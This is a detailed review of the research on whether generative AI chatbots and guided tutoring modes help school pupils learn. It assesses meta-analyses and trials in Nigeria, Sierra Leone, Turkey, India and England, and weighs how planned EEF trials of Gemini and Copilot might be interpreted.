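The Department for Education also wants products to track offloading and report it to teachers. Products should detect when a pupil clicks to reveal a solution, pastes text into an answer box, accepts an automatic suggestion for most of the answer, or asks the software to do the work. This could help a teacher notice a pupil who gets perfect homework marks by copying, but the measure is crude because it would count pasting in a paragraph she drafted herself and miss an answer she typed out from another chatbot on her phone.

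Guided Learning and the Study and Learn Agent come fairly close to what the department wants from a tutor, but pupils can easily leave these modes, which seems to fall short of its standards unless a school prevents it. Standard Gemini and Copilot are much further away, which is awkward for the science revision trial because one of its arms will use standard mode. The Education Endowment Foundation asked research teams to test general chatbots in a way that complies with safety standards, and it cited the department's. It may not have had the rules on direct answers in mind, since its examples of what teams might need to address were data privacy, security, intellectual property and safeguarding. In any case, researchers can't find out whether direct answers harm learning without giving them to some pupils.

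The rule on worked examples is also open to challenge. Research on cognitive load has often found that beginners learn more from studying a complete solution than from trying to solve a problem they have no method for. A pupil who has never seen a pair of simultaneous equations solved may need to see a full solution before a hint can help her. The department says it may change its list as evidence comes in, and it would be sensible to revisit this rule.

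### What the meta-analyses found

*The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* (Han, Peng and Liu, 2025), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 68 experiments and quasi-experiments (studies with a comparison group but no random assignment). It found that generative AI improved learning outcomes by an average of 0.45 SD (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.47), far above the best headline result in the EEF's completed technology trials.

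This evidence doesn't justify expecting an effect of 0.45 SD in an English classroom. Han and colleagues estimated that 95% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies and 5% from chance. The average therefore combines uses of AI that worked very well with others that had little effect or perhaps did some harm. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow for results that vary so much. The 68 studies produced 337 effect sizes, about five each, and results from the same students aren't independent evidence.

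The Education Endowment Foundation summarises three other meta-analyses, all favourable, but doesn't give their effect sizes. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a positive overall effect across 26 studies in settings from primary schools to universities. Ma and Zhong found a significant positive effect on learning outcomes and a reduction in cognitive load. Dong (2026) found that generative AI improved educational outcomes, including writing and higher-order thinking, more than traditional approaches did, though results differed between countries. These reviews probably include many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

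Han and colleagues reviewed 68 studies, only about 14 of which took place outside higher education. This limits how far their findings apply to the EEF's trials in schools. They found stronger effects in primary and secondary schools, and in the natural sciences, which is encouraging for a trial of GCSE science. But 14 studies spread across all school ages, subjects and types of AI are too few to show much about any one of them.

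Most of the research is also short-term, and Han and colleagues found larger effects in shorter interventions and smaller samples. Pupils may enjoy a chatbot for a few sessions and then lose interest, or rely on it more as they get used to it. The larger effects in smaller samples may reflect publication bias. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its effect is large, and journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published small studies tend to overstate the benefit.

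The third weakness is that researchers often write tests that stick closely to what the AI tool covered. Another meta-analysis, Hu, Pang and Xing's *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes*, found an average effect of 0.98 SD on researchers' own tests and 0.56 SD on standardised tests. It also found 1.22 SD in small samples but about 0.5 SD in medium and large ones. These weaknesses suggest that a good part of the average benefit comes from how researchers ran the studies. They don't account for all of it, and even the lower figures would be impressive if they held up in schools.

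Some of the pooled figures are too imprecise to be of much use. *Generative AI in higher education* (Liu, Xie and Xu, 2026) combined 33 studies of university students and found an average effect of 1.10 SD on intellectual outcomes. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 2.10, so the average effect could be anywhere from a small benefit to one larger than almost any teaching method has produced.

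Microsoft (2025), which has a commercial interest in stressing good news, acknowledged in its report on learning outcomes that there were not yet many large studies, that few covered school pupils, and that there were no long-term data.

### The World Bank's trial in Nigeria

One of the best-known school trials supporting the optimists' case took place in Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, evaluated a six-week after-school programme for students in their first year of senior secondary school. The students practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. The researchers chose at random who could attend, and the comparison group attended school as normal.

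Students who got a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English, the main outcome, was 0.23 SD. They took the test on paper, so the gains reflect what they had learned rather than help from the tool. They also did better in their regular end-of-year exams, which covered much more than the programme had, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a test tailored to the sessions.

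De Simone and colleagues equated the gains to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling. On the EEF's scale, 0.23 SD is three months. The conversions differ mainly because they are based on very different amounts of progress in a normal year, and English schools should give more weight to the 0.23 SD figure.

Besides Copilot, the programme gave students extra hours of English, a teacher in the room, planned activities, and time on computers with an internet connection. The comparison group got none of this, so the trial can't show how much the students would have gained from the same extra hours with a teacher and a textbook. It is good evidence that a well-run programme built around a general-purpose chatbot can teach teenagers something they retain without the chatbot, but a 13-year-old using Gemini at home won't have the rest of the programme.

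## Does guided AI improve maths homework?

Verian's trial will test Gemini on pupils in roughly that position. In up to 51 schools, one group of Year 9 pupils will use Guided Learning for six weeks while another keeps its usual maths homework support. Both groups will then take a maths test in class.

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) has announced few other details of the maths trial. It doesn't say whether pupils will use Gemini for help with their normal homework or do Gemini sessions instead, and these would be quite different trials. A pupil who does her normal homework with Gemini's help keeps her usual practice and gains something like a tutor. If Gemini replaces the homework, she also depends on it to choose suitable questions. The EEF promises an unaided test in the science revision trial but doesn't describe the maths test as unaided, although a supervised classroom test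 presumably rules out chatbots.

### What pupils use now

Many English schools now set maths homework online. Eedi, a British company with its own maths platform, tested that platform on 2,901 Year 7 pupils in 20 schools in 2023–24 and asked the comparison group to carry on as normal. According to Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics*, 89% of the comparison group used platforms such as Sparx or MathsWatch. Elsewhere, Eedi describes the 89% as teachers who used such software in their maths classrooms, so the share using it for homework may be lower. Schools that volunteer to test a maths platform may also be keener on software than most.

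Platforms of this kind typically set questions, mark the answers at once and offer a video when a pupil is stuck. A pupil who can't expand 3(x + 4) can watch someone expand a similar bracket and then try again. She already gets instant marking and plenty of practice, two of the main benefits that supporters of chatbots promise. Gemini can add a reply to her own working. If she writes 3x + 4, it can respond with a question about what the 3 should do to the 4.

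This makes the comparison demanding, but it is the right one for a head teacher deciding whether Guided Learning is better than what the school already uses. Eedi's results give some idea of what a good product can achieve. Pupils on its platform were 0.17 SD ahead of usual practice after one year and 0.30 SD ahead after two, without using its AI tutor. Eedi puts the typical effect in education trials at about 0.10 SD. Six weeks with a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to raise scores more than a year on a platform built for school maths, unless Verian's test closely follows the homework topics.

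AI tools don't always beat ordinary software. Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked at tools that explain material or guide practice in the November update of Stanford's evidence review. Some improved learning, but several studies found no immediate benefit over static materials or standard online practice platforms. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) described two studies by the same researcher. One gave tentative evidence that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling pupils in American middle schools. In the other, an AI assistant hurt college students' grades.

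Pupils in Verian's comparison group may also use chatbots on their own. If they copy chatbot answers into Sparx, as Walker and colleagues suspect students on an American maths platform did once ChatGPT came out, Guided Learning will be compared with a less effective way of doing homework. But they may also start using Guided Learning. Phillips (2026) announced in November, in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, that Google is bringing the feature to Search and Google Classroom, so some pupils may come across it without looking for it.

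### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

The most direct evidence on Guided Learning comes from *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who are learning least. The paper reports a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned 48 maths classes, half to Guided Learning and half to ordinary lessons.

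Teachers in the Guided Learning classes were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours. They introduced the topic and paired pupils at a shared tablet or computer, with prepared questions to get them started. One pupil typed while the other took notes and helped think the problem through. The teacher then led a class discussion and summed up.

The Guided Learning classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. The researchers equate their estimate to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. On the EEF's scale, which is a better guide for an English school, it is three months' progress.

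The evidence is less solid than the headline figure suggests. According to the appendix, the Guided Learning classes began about 0.17 SD behind in maths. The headline figure adjusts for this, and without the adjustment the estimate is 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. Adjusting for earlier scores is standard practice, and the researchers had registered their analysis plan in advance, so they don't appear to have chosen the adjustment to get a better result.

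The whole gain also came from grade 8, where pupils with Gemini did about 0.35 SD better than the comparison group. In grade 7, pupils with Gemini did 0.078 SD worse. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so that loss may be due to chance, but the gap between the grades is large and the researchers don't explain it. Verian's pupils are closer in age to grade 8 pupils than to grade 7 pupils.

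Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Based on the researchers' figures, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, one who started at the average gained about 0.25 SD, and one who started one SD below it gained about 0.06 SD.

Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 18 November 2025, with just under three weeks of lessons left in the trial. The researchers accepted the change because any school would have got the same update. Their result is therefore an average over two models, and Verian's pupils will probably use neither. Newer models are better at maths, but they aren't necessarily better at holding back an answer.

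### The effect of offering Gemini

The 0.258 SD figure is an "intention-to-treat" estimate. It measures the effect of offering Gemini to a class, regardless of how much each pupil used it. Only 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the planned 12 hours.

Leaving out the other 31% would probably make Gemini look better than it is, because the ordinary classes also include pupils who miss a lot of lessons, and nobody can tell which of them would have missed the Gemini ones.

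The researchers can still estimate the effect of using Gemini as planned by scaling up the effect of the offer:

effect on pupils who used it = effect of offering it ÷ share of pupils who used it

Dividing 0.258 SD by 69% gives 0.37 SD. The researchers' own calculation, based on the same principle, gives 0.380 SD. This method credits the entire gain to pupils who completed 12 hours and assumes that a pupil who did ten hours gained nothing. That is unlikely, so 0.380 SD is probably too high.

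The difference between offering pupils guided AI and getting them to use it matters much more for homework than for lessons. In Sierra Leone, Gemini sessions were timetabled. Each school had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, and the researchers had set up pupils' accounts to work only in Guided Learning mode. Even so, conversations in which pupils mainly wanted solutions accounted for 25% of messages in the first week, falling to 6% in the last. A teacher walking round the room probably helped to bring this down. A pupil working alone at home may never stop asking for solutions, and may be able to leave the guided mode altogether.

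She may also never open it. The LearnLM team and Fab AI note that voluntary use of new tools often hovers around 5%, and they were surprised by how much pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini. Suppose Guided Learning raises scores by 0.2 SD for pupils who use it properly and does nothing for the rest. What Verian measures would then depend mostly on how many do:

| Pupils who use it properly | Average effect across the whole group | On the EEF's scale |
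| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.20 SD | 3 months |
| 50% | 0.10 SD | 2 months |
| 25% | 0.05 SD | 1 month |
| 5% | 0.01 SD | 0 months |

A trial of 51 schools may well miss the smaller effects. Verian hasn't published its calculations, but a Google-backed trial in India offers a useful comparison. Its registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Valdes Aspillaga and colleagues, 2026), reports an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.206 SD with 100 classes. If Verian randomises schools or classes and gets similar precision, it will reliably detect only an effect like the one in the top row. If a quarter of pupils use Gemini, those pupils would have to gain about 0.8 SD each for the trial to reliably detect the effect.

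Uptake is therefore one of the trial's results. If only one pupil in ten uses Guided Learning at home, a head teacher should know that before building a homework policy around it, even if it teaches that pupil well. Verian could raise uptake by having teachers set and check the sessions, but the trial would then partly measure the teachers' effort.

### Why the result may not carry over

Guided Learning could do less for homework in England than it did for lessons in Sierra Leone, and not only because of low uptake. The Sierra Leone classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers, prepared questions, pair work and a fixed lesson structure, while the other classes had ordinary lessons. The pair work and the excitement of new equipment might explain some of the difference between the classes, and teachers reported pupils rushing to class. Training can't explain it, because all the teachers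 had the same training. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this and describes the teachers' contribution as just as essential as Gemini's.

Google also had a stake in the outcome. Its staff led the project and the writing of the report, with support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation. The trial had good safeguards. Fab AI led the evaluation, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half the questions covered material from outside the trial period, so the test covered more than the Gemini lessons. But Google still helped to choose the setting and design the lessons, and it had a strong incentive to give its product good conditions. Verian has no product to sell, and the pupils in its trial will use Gemini in conditions that suit it less well.

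### The Eedi trials in British schools

Eedi and Google have worked together on trials with pupils much more like Verian's. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10 at five UK secondary schools, whose classes used Eedi's platform for an hour a week. Pupils who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a pre-written hint or a live chat, depending on their group. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, Google's family of teaching models. Human tutors checked every message from LearnLM before the pupil saw it.

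| Help after a wrong answer | Got the same question right on a second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Most of the attention went to LearnLM's lead of 5.5 percentage points over human tutors on the next topic. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true lead could easily be zero. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. One possible explanation, from the Mr Barton Maths podcast, is that human tutors had little time and tended to cut pupils' thinking short, while LearnLM kept asking questions.

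For homework, the comparison with hints is more useful, because most pupils have no human tutor but many have a website with built-in help. LearnLM was ten points ahead of the hints, and the researchers were almost certain the lead was real. The evidence is still modest, because the outcome was a single multiple-choice question soon after the chat. Pupils in the chat group also switched between LearnLM and human tutors, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of either over a term. Eedi calls it a small first study and not definitive proof.

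Verian may learn more from the tutors' corrections than from the scores. The tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM would go on asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. One tutor imitated the typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" During homework, nobody will be there to notice this and let the pupil move on, so she will probably close the window or ask a different chatbot.

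A second trial began in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. One group gets Eedi's usual videos and practice questions when they make a mistake, another gets a human tutor, and two get an AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also has information about the pupil's earlier work. Each pupil stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardised test, STAR Maths. These two design choices address the biggest weaknesses of the first trial.

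The second trial mainly tests whether the extra information helps. According to its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), the trial had a 99% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between the two AI groups, but only a 59% chance of detecting 0.1 SD. Those figures assumed 1,200 pupils, so the actual chances should be slightly better.

Even a strong result wouldn't answer Verian's question, because human tutors again check every AI message. Eedi's AI tutor starts only when a pupil gets a question wrong, and it sticks to the idea behind that question. Eedi stresses that it is not a general-purpose chatbot for homework help. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but doesn't seem to have published any by early December. It is also involved in a larger trial, *Bridging the Gap*, with about 5,900 pupils in 2026–27.

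### Google's unpublished results

Google and Fab AI are running a series of trials of Guided Learning, and the Sierra Leone trial seems to be the only one with published test scores. In June 2026 Ghahramani said that more trials were under way and that Google would publish the results as each one finished.

The Indian maths trial should be the next to report. The researchers planned to include 4,150 pupils in grades 8 and 9, the same age as Verian's, from seven schools in the City Montessori School network. Half of the classes were to use Guided Learning in about half of their maths lessons for eight or nine weeks. The researchers are also measuring metacognition, how well pupils monitor and control their own thinking.

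Only some early figures on conversations have come out so far. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* reports that in nearly three out of four conversations in India, pupils were trying to understand the material and not just pushing for an answer. The figure for Sierra Leone was 91%. The two may not be strictly comparable, but the Indian figure suggests that plenty of pupils want the answer even with a teacher in the room.

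The researchers have probably analysed the Indian test scores already. Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman have written a plan for a further trial, in science, with about 9,000 pupils from the same network, which was still listed as ongoing in August. The plan uses a figure from an earlier trial there that measures how similar classmates' scores are after allowing for their starting points, and calculating it would require final test scores. Google released the Sierra Leone report six months after lessons ended. In the Indian maths trial, the lessons with Gemini were due to end in February 2026 and the whole trial at the end of June, so a report on the same schedule would have come out in August. A delay could have many innocent reasons, but when a company has published one good result and not yet published another, it is wise to allow that the good one may be better than average.

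### What Verian's result would show

If the Gemini group does better, schools will have good evidence that offering Guided Learning works better than their current homework support, even though some pupils will ignore it. This would strengthen the optimists' case more than the Sierra Leone result did, because Gemini would have worked with much less help from teachers, and often in comparison with decent software. But it wouldn't prove that the guiding questions were responsible. Pupils might have spent longer on their homework because Gemini was new, and six weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

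A null result, with no clear difference between the groups, looks most likely, given the strong comparison and the problem of uptake. Its meaning would depend on how much pupils used Gemini. If they hardly opened it, we would learn a lot about giving teenagers an optional homework tool but very little about how well Guided Learning teaches. If most used it every week, Gemini would have roughly matched the schools' existing support, which might be good news for a school that pays for a homework platform. The confidence interval would also matter, because an interval from −0.10 to 0.15 SD would count as null but wouldn't rule out two months of extra or lost progress.

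A negative result would weaken the case that companies can prevent harm through design, since Google built this mode to stop pupils from skipping the thinking. It wouldn't prove that cognitive offloading was the cause. Pupils might have switched to the standard mode and copied the answers, but they might also have got fed up with the questions and done less maths, or missed out on practice with a platform that suited them better. Verian could check the chat records for copying, if it collects them. Whatever the cause, a school with a homework platform that works would have a good reason to keep it.

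## Does revision with AI hold up in a test without it?

Homework is hard to supervise, so Verian's result will depend heavily on whether pupils open Gemini at all during the six weeks. The Behavioural Insights Team's trial is easier to supervise because it tests a revision session. Year 10 pupils will revise GCSE science with a chatbot in guided mode, a chatbot in standard mode, or no AI. One to two weeks later, they will take a test without AI.

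The Education Endowment Foundation hasn't announced whether schools will choose between Copilot and Gemini, how long the session will last or which topics it will cover. It also hasn't said what the pupils without AI will do, which could affect the result more than any of these. In schools, Copilot opens in its guided mode by default, so pupils in the standard arm will need a different setting, and someone will have to stop pupils in the guided arm from switching modes.

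The delay before the test is one of the best features of the design. Straight after a session, a pupil may do well just because they still remember the chatbot's explanation. The benefits of effortful practice tend to appear later, so an immediate test could miss much of the harm that pessimists predict. But the delay also gives pupils a week or two to revise the same topic however they like. The team could reduce this problem by not announcing the test in advance and by asking pupils afterwards what revision they had done.

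### What each comparison isolates

| Arms compared | What the gap measures | What else could affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard mode and no AI | The effect of revising with an ordinary chatbot | Novelty, and how good the revision without AI is |
| Guided mode and no AI | The effect of replacing ordinary revision with guided AI | Novelty, and how good the revision without AI is |
| Guided mode and standard mode | The effect of the guidance | How much material pupils get through |

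A head teacher deciding whether to change how pupils revise needs the comparisons of each AI mode with revision without AI. The comparison between the two modes is more useful for the argument between optimists and pessimists, because both groups get the novelty of a chatbot and only the guidance differs.

Guidance also slows pupils down. A pupil who has to answer questions about the heart may never reach the lungs, while a classmate in standard mode reads about both. The trial should count this disadvantage, but it means that pupils in guided mode could score lower overall even if guided mode teaches each topic better.

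The three gaps are linked by simple arithmetic:

guided − no AI = (guided − standard) + (standard − no AI)

Suppose guided mode beats standard mode by four marks, and standard mode does two marks worse than no AI. A company could truthfully advertise the four-mark gap, but a school would gain only two marks over using no AI.

### Four possible results

The scores below are invented. They assume a test out of 50 on which two marks are worth 0.2 SD.

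| Result | Guided mode | Standard mode | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided mode helps and standard mode harms | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| Both modes help | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Both modes harm | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| Only standard mode helps | 25 | 27 | 25 |

If guided mode helps and standard mode harms, then whether AI is good for revision depends on the mode, and schools would have a strong reason to use guided mode and stop pupils from leaving it. The two AI arms average 25, the same as the arm without AI. A trial that let half the AI group use each mode and pooled their results would therefore find no effect, and people might conclude that AI makes no difference to revision.

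If both modes help equally, the benefit comes from having explanations on hand, and the guiding questions add nothing. The government's expectation that AI products should withhold answers would then look unnecessary, at least for revision. Pessimists could reply that pupils had already learned the material in class, so letting the chatbot do the thinking would do them less harm.

If both modes harmed pupils' learning, how bad that result would be depends on what the other pupils did. If they spent the session on past exam questions, the chatbots were less effective than one of the best ways to revise, which would not reflect badly on them. If they just reread their notes, the result would count much more against AI, and against Google's and Microsoft's claims to have designed their products to avoid the problem.

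If only standard mode helps, withholding answers has reduced pupils' learning. That would fit the research on worked examples and a similar result in an experiment with American students, though it would run against pessimists' warnings about copying.

The real scores will be harder to interpret. If the team fills all 63 places and randomises whole schools, each arm will have only 21 schools, and a two-mark gap could be hard to distinguish from chance. All three arms could also score about the same, since one session is a small part of a GCSE course.

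### The Turkish maths experiment

The closest precedent is an experiment in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared the same kinds of arms: an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed for tutoring, and no AI. The figures here come from the 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

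Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part, in about 50 classes. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's maths. A teacher first reviewed a topic and solved an example on the board. Students then worked through practice problems before taking an exam without notes, books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

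The arms differed only during practice. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had laptops with GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the classes without AI:

| What students practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
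| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but cut exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no significant difference to exam scores. Judged on practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

The 17% drop looks large partly because the average was low. It amounts to 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD. Judging by the standard errors, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. The estimate for GPT Tutor is more precise, and a loss or gain much bigger than 0.1 SD is unlikely. GPT Tutor therefore removed most of the harm, but although its students did more than twice as well in practice, they did no better on the exam.

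This was a careful experiment, with independent graders and an analysis plan registered in advance. But all the students went to one school and were unusually advantaged. About three-quarters had two parents with degrees, and 62% had a private tutor. They also took the exam straight after practising, so the experiment measured what they could do minutes after losing access to the chatbot. The Behavioural Insights Team will measure what students still know a week or two later.

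### Why the two chatbots had different effects

Bastani and colleagues told GPT Base to help the student solve the problem and to follow her instructions carefully. If she asked for an answer, it usually gave her one. They told GPT Tutor never to give the full solution, to ask what she had tried so far, and to start with as little help as possible.

Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the solution to every problem and a list of likely mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor had the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and a warning that students might think the slope was 2 instead of 2/3. If a student was stuck, it was supposed to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

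GPT Base had no such help, and GPT-4 was poor at these problems by today's standards. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. The exam scores therefore have two possible explanations. Students might have learned wrong methods from GPT Base, or they might have used it to avoid thinking.

The researchers favour the second explanation. If GPT Base had misled students, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Its errors of logic badly hurt practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. Students also seemed to miss its simple arithmetic slips as often as its errors of logic, which suggests they were copying without checking. This fits the chat records, in which students using GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those using GPT Tutor sent more messages and increasingly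 tried the problems themselves.

This matters for the new trial because Copilot and Gemini now make far fewer mistakes in school-level work. If copying caused the harm, a more accurate chatbot won't prevent it and might make copying more tempting. A chatbot that is nearly always correct may still do harm, but this experiment provides only weak evidence of it. For problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 percentage points and not statistically significant.

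GPT Tutor also had the advantages of withholding answers and having the teachers' notes. Nobody can tell from the exam scores how much each contributed. The science revision trial should give a cleaner test of guidance, because the same company's guided and standard modes are likely to be about equally accurate. It will probably also be a harder test for guided mode, because students couldn't switch GPT Tutor into an ordinary chatbot and a teacher had prepared it for every question.

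### Chatbots and note-taking in English schools

An experiment in England was closer to the new trial in its pupils and timing. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues tested 405 Year 10 pupils in seven schools in 2024 and analysed the results of 344. An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team came from Microsoft Research and Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs one of England's exam boards.

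Pupils studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, about half took notes, and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. The researchers suggested ways to use each method, such as asking about difficult sentences or looking for connections between ideas. They didn't tell pupils about the test, which came three days later.

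| Test without AI | Notes, compared with chatbot | Notes and chatbot, compared with chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from the passage (out of 20) | +1.9 marks | +0.6 marks |
| Understanding (out of 12) | +1.0 marks | +0.4 marks |
| Free recall (out of 50) | +1.0 marks | No clear difference |

Pupils remembered and understood more after taking notes than after using the chatbot. For facts, the advantage was 0.44 standard deviations, which is large for 15 minutes' work. Adding the chatbot to note-taking seemed to reduce the benefit, although the researchers hadn't designed the experiment for that comparison. Pupils thought the chatbot had helped them more than notes had, and 42% preferred it, compared with 27% who preferred notes.

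The experiment can't show that the chatbot harmed these pupils' learning, because Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passages. Using the chatbot may have been better than reading alone and still worse than taking notes. The researchers left out a reading-only group partly because they couldn't recruit enough pupils, and partly because they thought reading alone would be too easy to beat.

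The Behavioural Insights Team has to make a similar choice for its arm without AI. If those pupils may revise however they like, some will take notes or test themselves, and many will reread a revision guide. That would fairly represent the revision that AI would replace. If the team gives them a good set of practice questions, the comparison becomes tougher for AI, and standard mode could come last even if it is no worse than what most pupils do now.

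The chatbot in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5, which was already dated in 2024. The model's age probably matters less here than in the Turkish experiment, since explaining a short passage is much easier than solving the maths problems used there. A newer model could explain apartheid more clearly, but the pupil might still not use the explanation.

### What the reviews concluded before the newest studies

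Both experiments are among the 20 studies in Fesler and colleagues' March 2026 review from Stanford University, which found mixed results once students lost access to AI. In one American university course, for example, AI feedback and a tutoring chatbot improved students' discrete maths homework but not their exam scores. In Brazil, AI feedback on practice essays raised high school students' marks in an important writing exam. The reviewers thought chatbots built for tutoring were more promising than general-purpose ones, a view that relied heavily on the Turkish result.

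The OECD's Digital Education Outlook 2026 similarly includes studies showing that the advantages of general-purpose AI tend to disappear or even reverse when students lose access, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* adds that general-purpose tools may improve written work without improving exam results, and that tools based on research into learning seem to do better.

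This is less of an independent confirmation than it looks, because the same Turkish school recurs across the sources. Tremolada's *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar* describes an experiment from the OECD's report in which maths performance rose by 48% with AI and fell by 17% without it. Those figures come from the Turkish study. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites the OECD's finding that gains often disappear or reverse, alongside Stanford's own review, which had also used the Turkish study.

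### Where newer studies changed the picture

By November the Stanford review had grown to 52 studies, and some of the new ones conflict with the Turkish result. Walker, Fesler and colleagues now think the important distinction is between students using AI to understand something and using it to produce work for them, though neither use has a consistent effect.

The best counterexample is an experiment with 211 American undergraduates, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. In half of the sessions, they could use any generative AI and had ordinary ChatGPT open on their computers. The other sessions banned AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and another about a week later.

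Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, an effect of 0.27 SD. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three-quarters of the gain had lasted. Their unaided essays in the second session were also clearer and more relevant to the question. These students had used the AI in standard mode, which didn't prevent them from asking for a finished essay.

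What students asked the AI for probably helps explain why the results differed from those in Turkey. More than half of the students with access to AI used it to explain concepts, and about a third used it to draft text. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept their test gains, while those who mainly asked for drafts wrote better essays at first and then lost that advantage. As in earlier experiments, though, students chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the two groups could also account for these results.

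The type of learning also differed. The Turkish students were practising how to solve problems, and a student who copies a solution misses the practice. The American students were learning new facts and ideas, which a good explanation can help with directly. GCSE science pupils have to know why metals conduct electricity and how to calculate a resistance, so standard mode could improve their answers to questions about facts and ideas but hurt their problem-solving. An average across the whole test would hide this, so it would be useful for the Behavioural Insights Team to report the two kinds of question separately.

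New evidence also suggests that withholding answers is not always better. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which 199 American college students got feedback from GPT-5. Some saw the answer and an explanation at once, and others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got hints first reported more mental effort and felt more independent, but they learned less. In another experiment, with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot made no significant difference to what they knew.

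Guided modes have had some success too. In Taiwan, 90 tenth-graders took part in an experiment with ChatGPT's study mode, which closely resembles the modes in the new trial. Those who used it did better on argumentation and critical thinking than pupils who got feedback from classmates or no extra help. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether the guidance itself helped.

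After the newer studies, a repeat of the Turkish result seems less likely than it did in March. They shouldn't reverse anyone's view, because the most favourable results for standard chatbots come from American undergraduates, who are older and probably better at studying alone than a typical Year 10 pupil. The two school experiments with an ordinary chatbot and a well-matched unaided test, in Turkey and England, still favour revision without the chatbot.

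### How long the gains last

Few researchers have waited even a week before testing students. These are some of those who did wait at least a few days:

| Learners | What the researchers compared | Delay | Result without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 344 Year 10 pupils in England | Chatbot and note-taking | 3 days | Worse with the chatbot |
| 58 American high school students | AI-adapted textbook with quizzes and ordinary digital textbook | 3–7 days | Better with AI |
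| 211 American undergraduates | Any AI tools and no AI | About a week | Better with AI |
| 22 American student programmers | AI coding assistant and human partner | About a week | Bigger drop in performance after AI |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT and traditional study | 45 days | Worse with ChatGPT |

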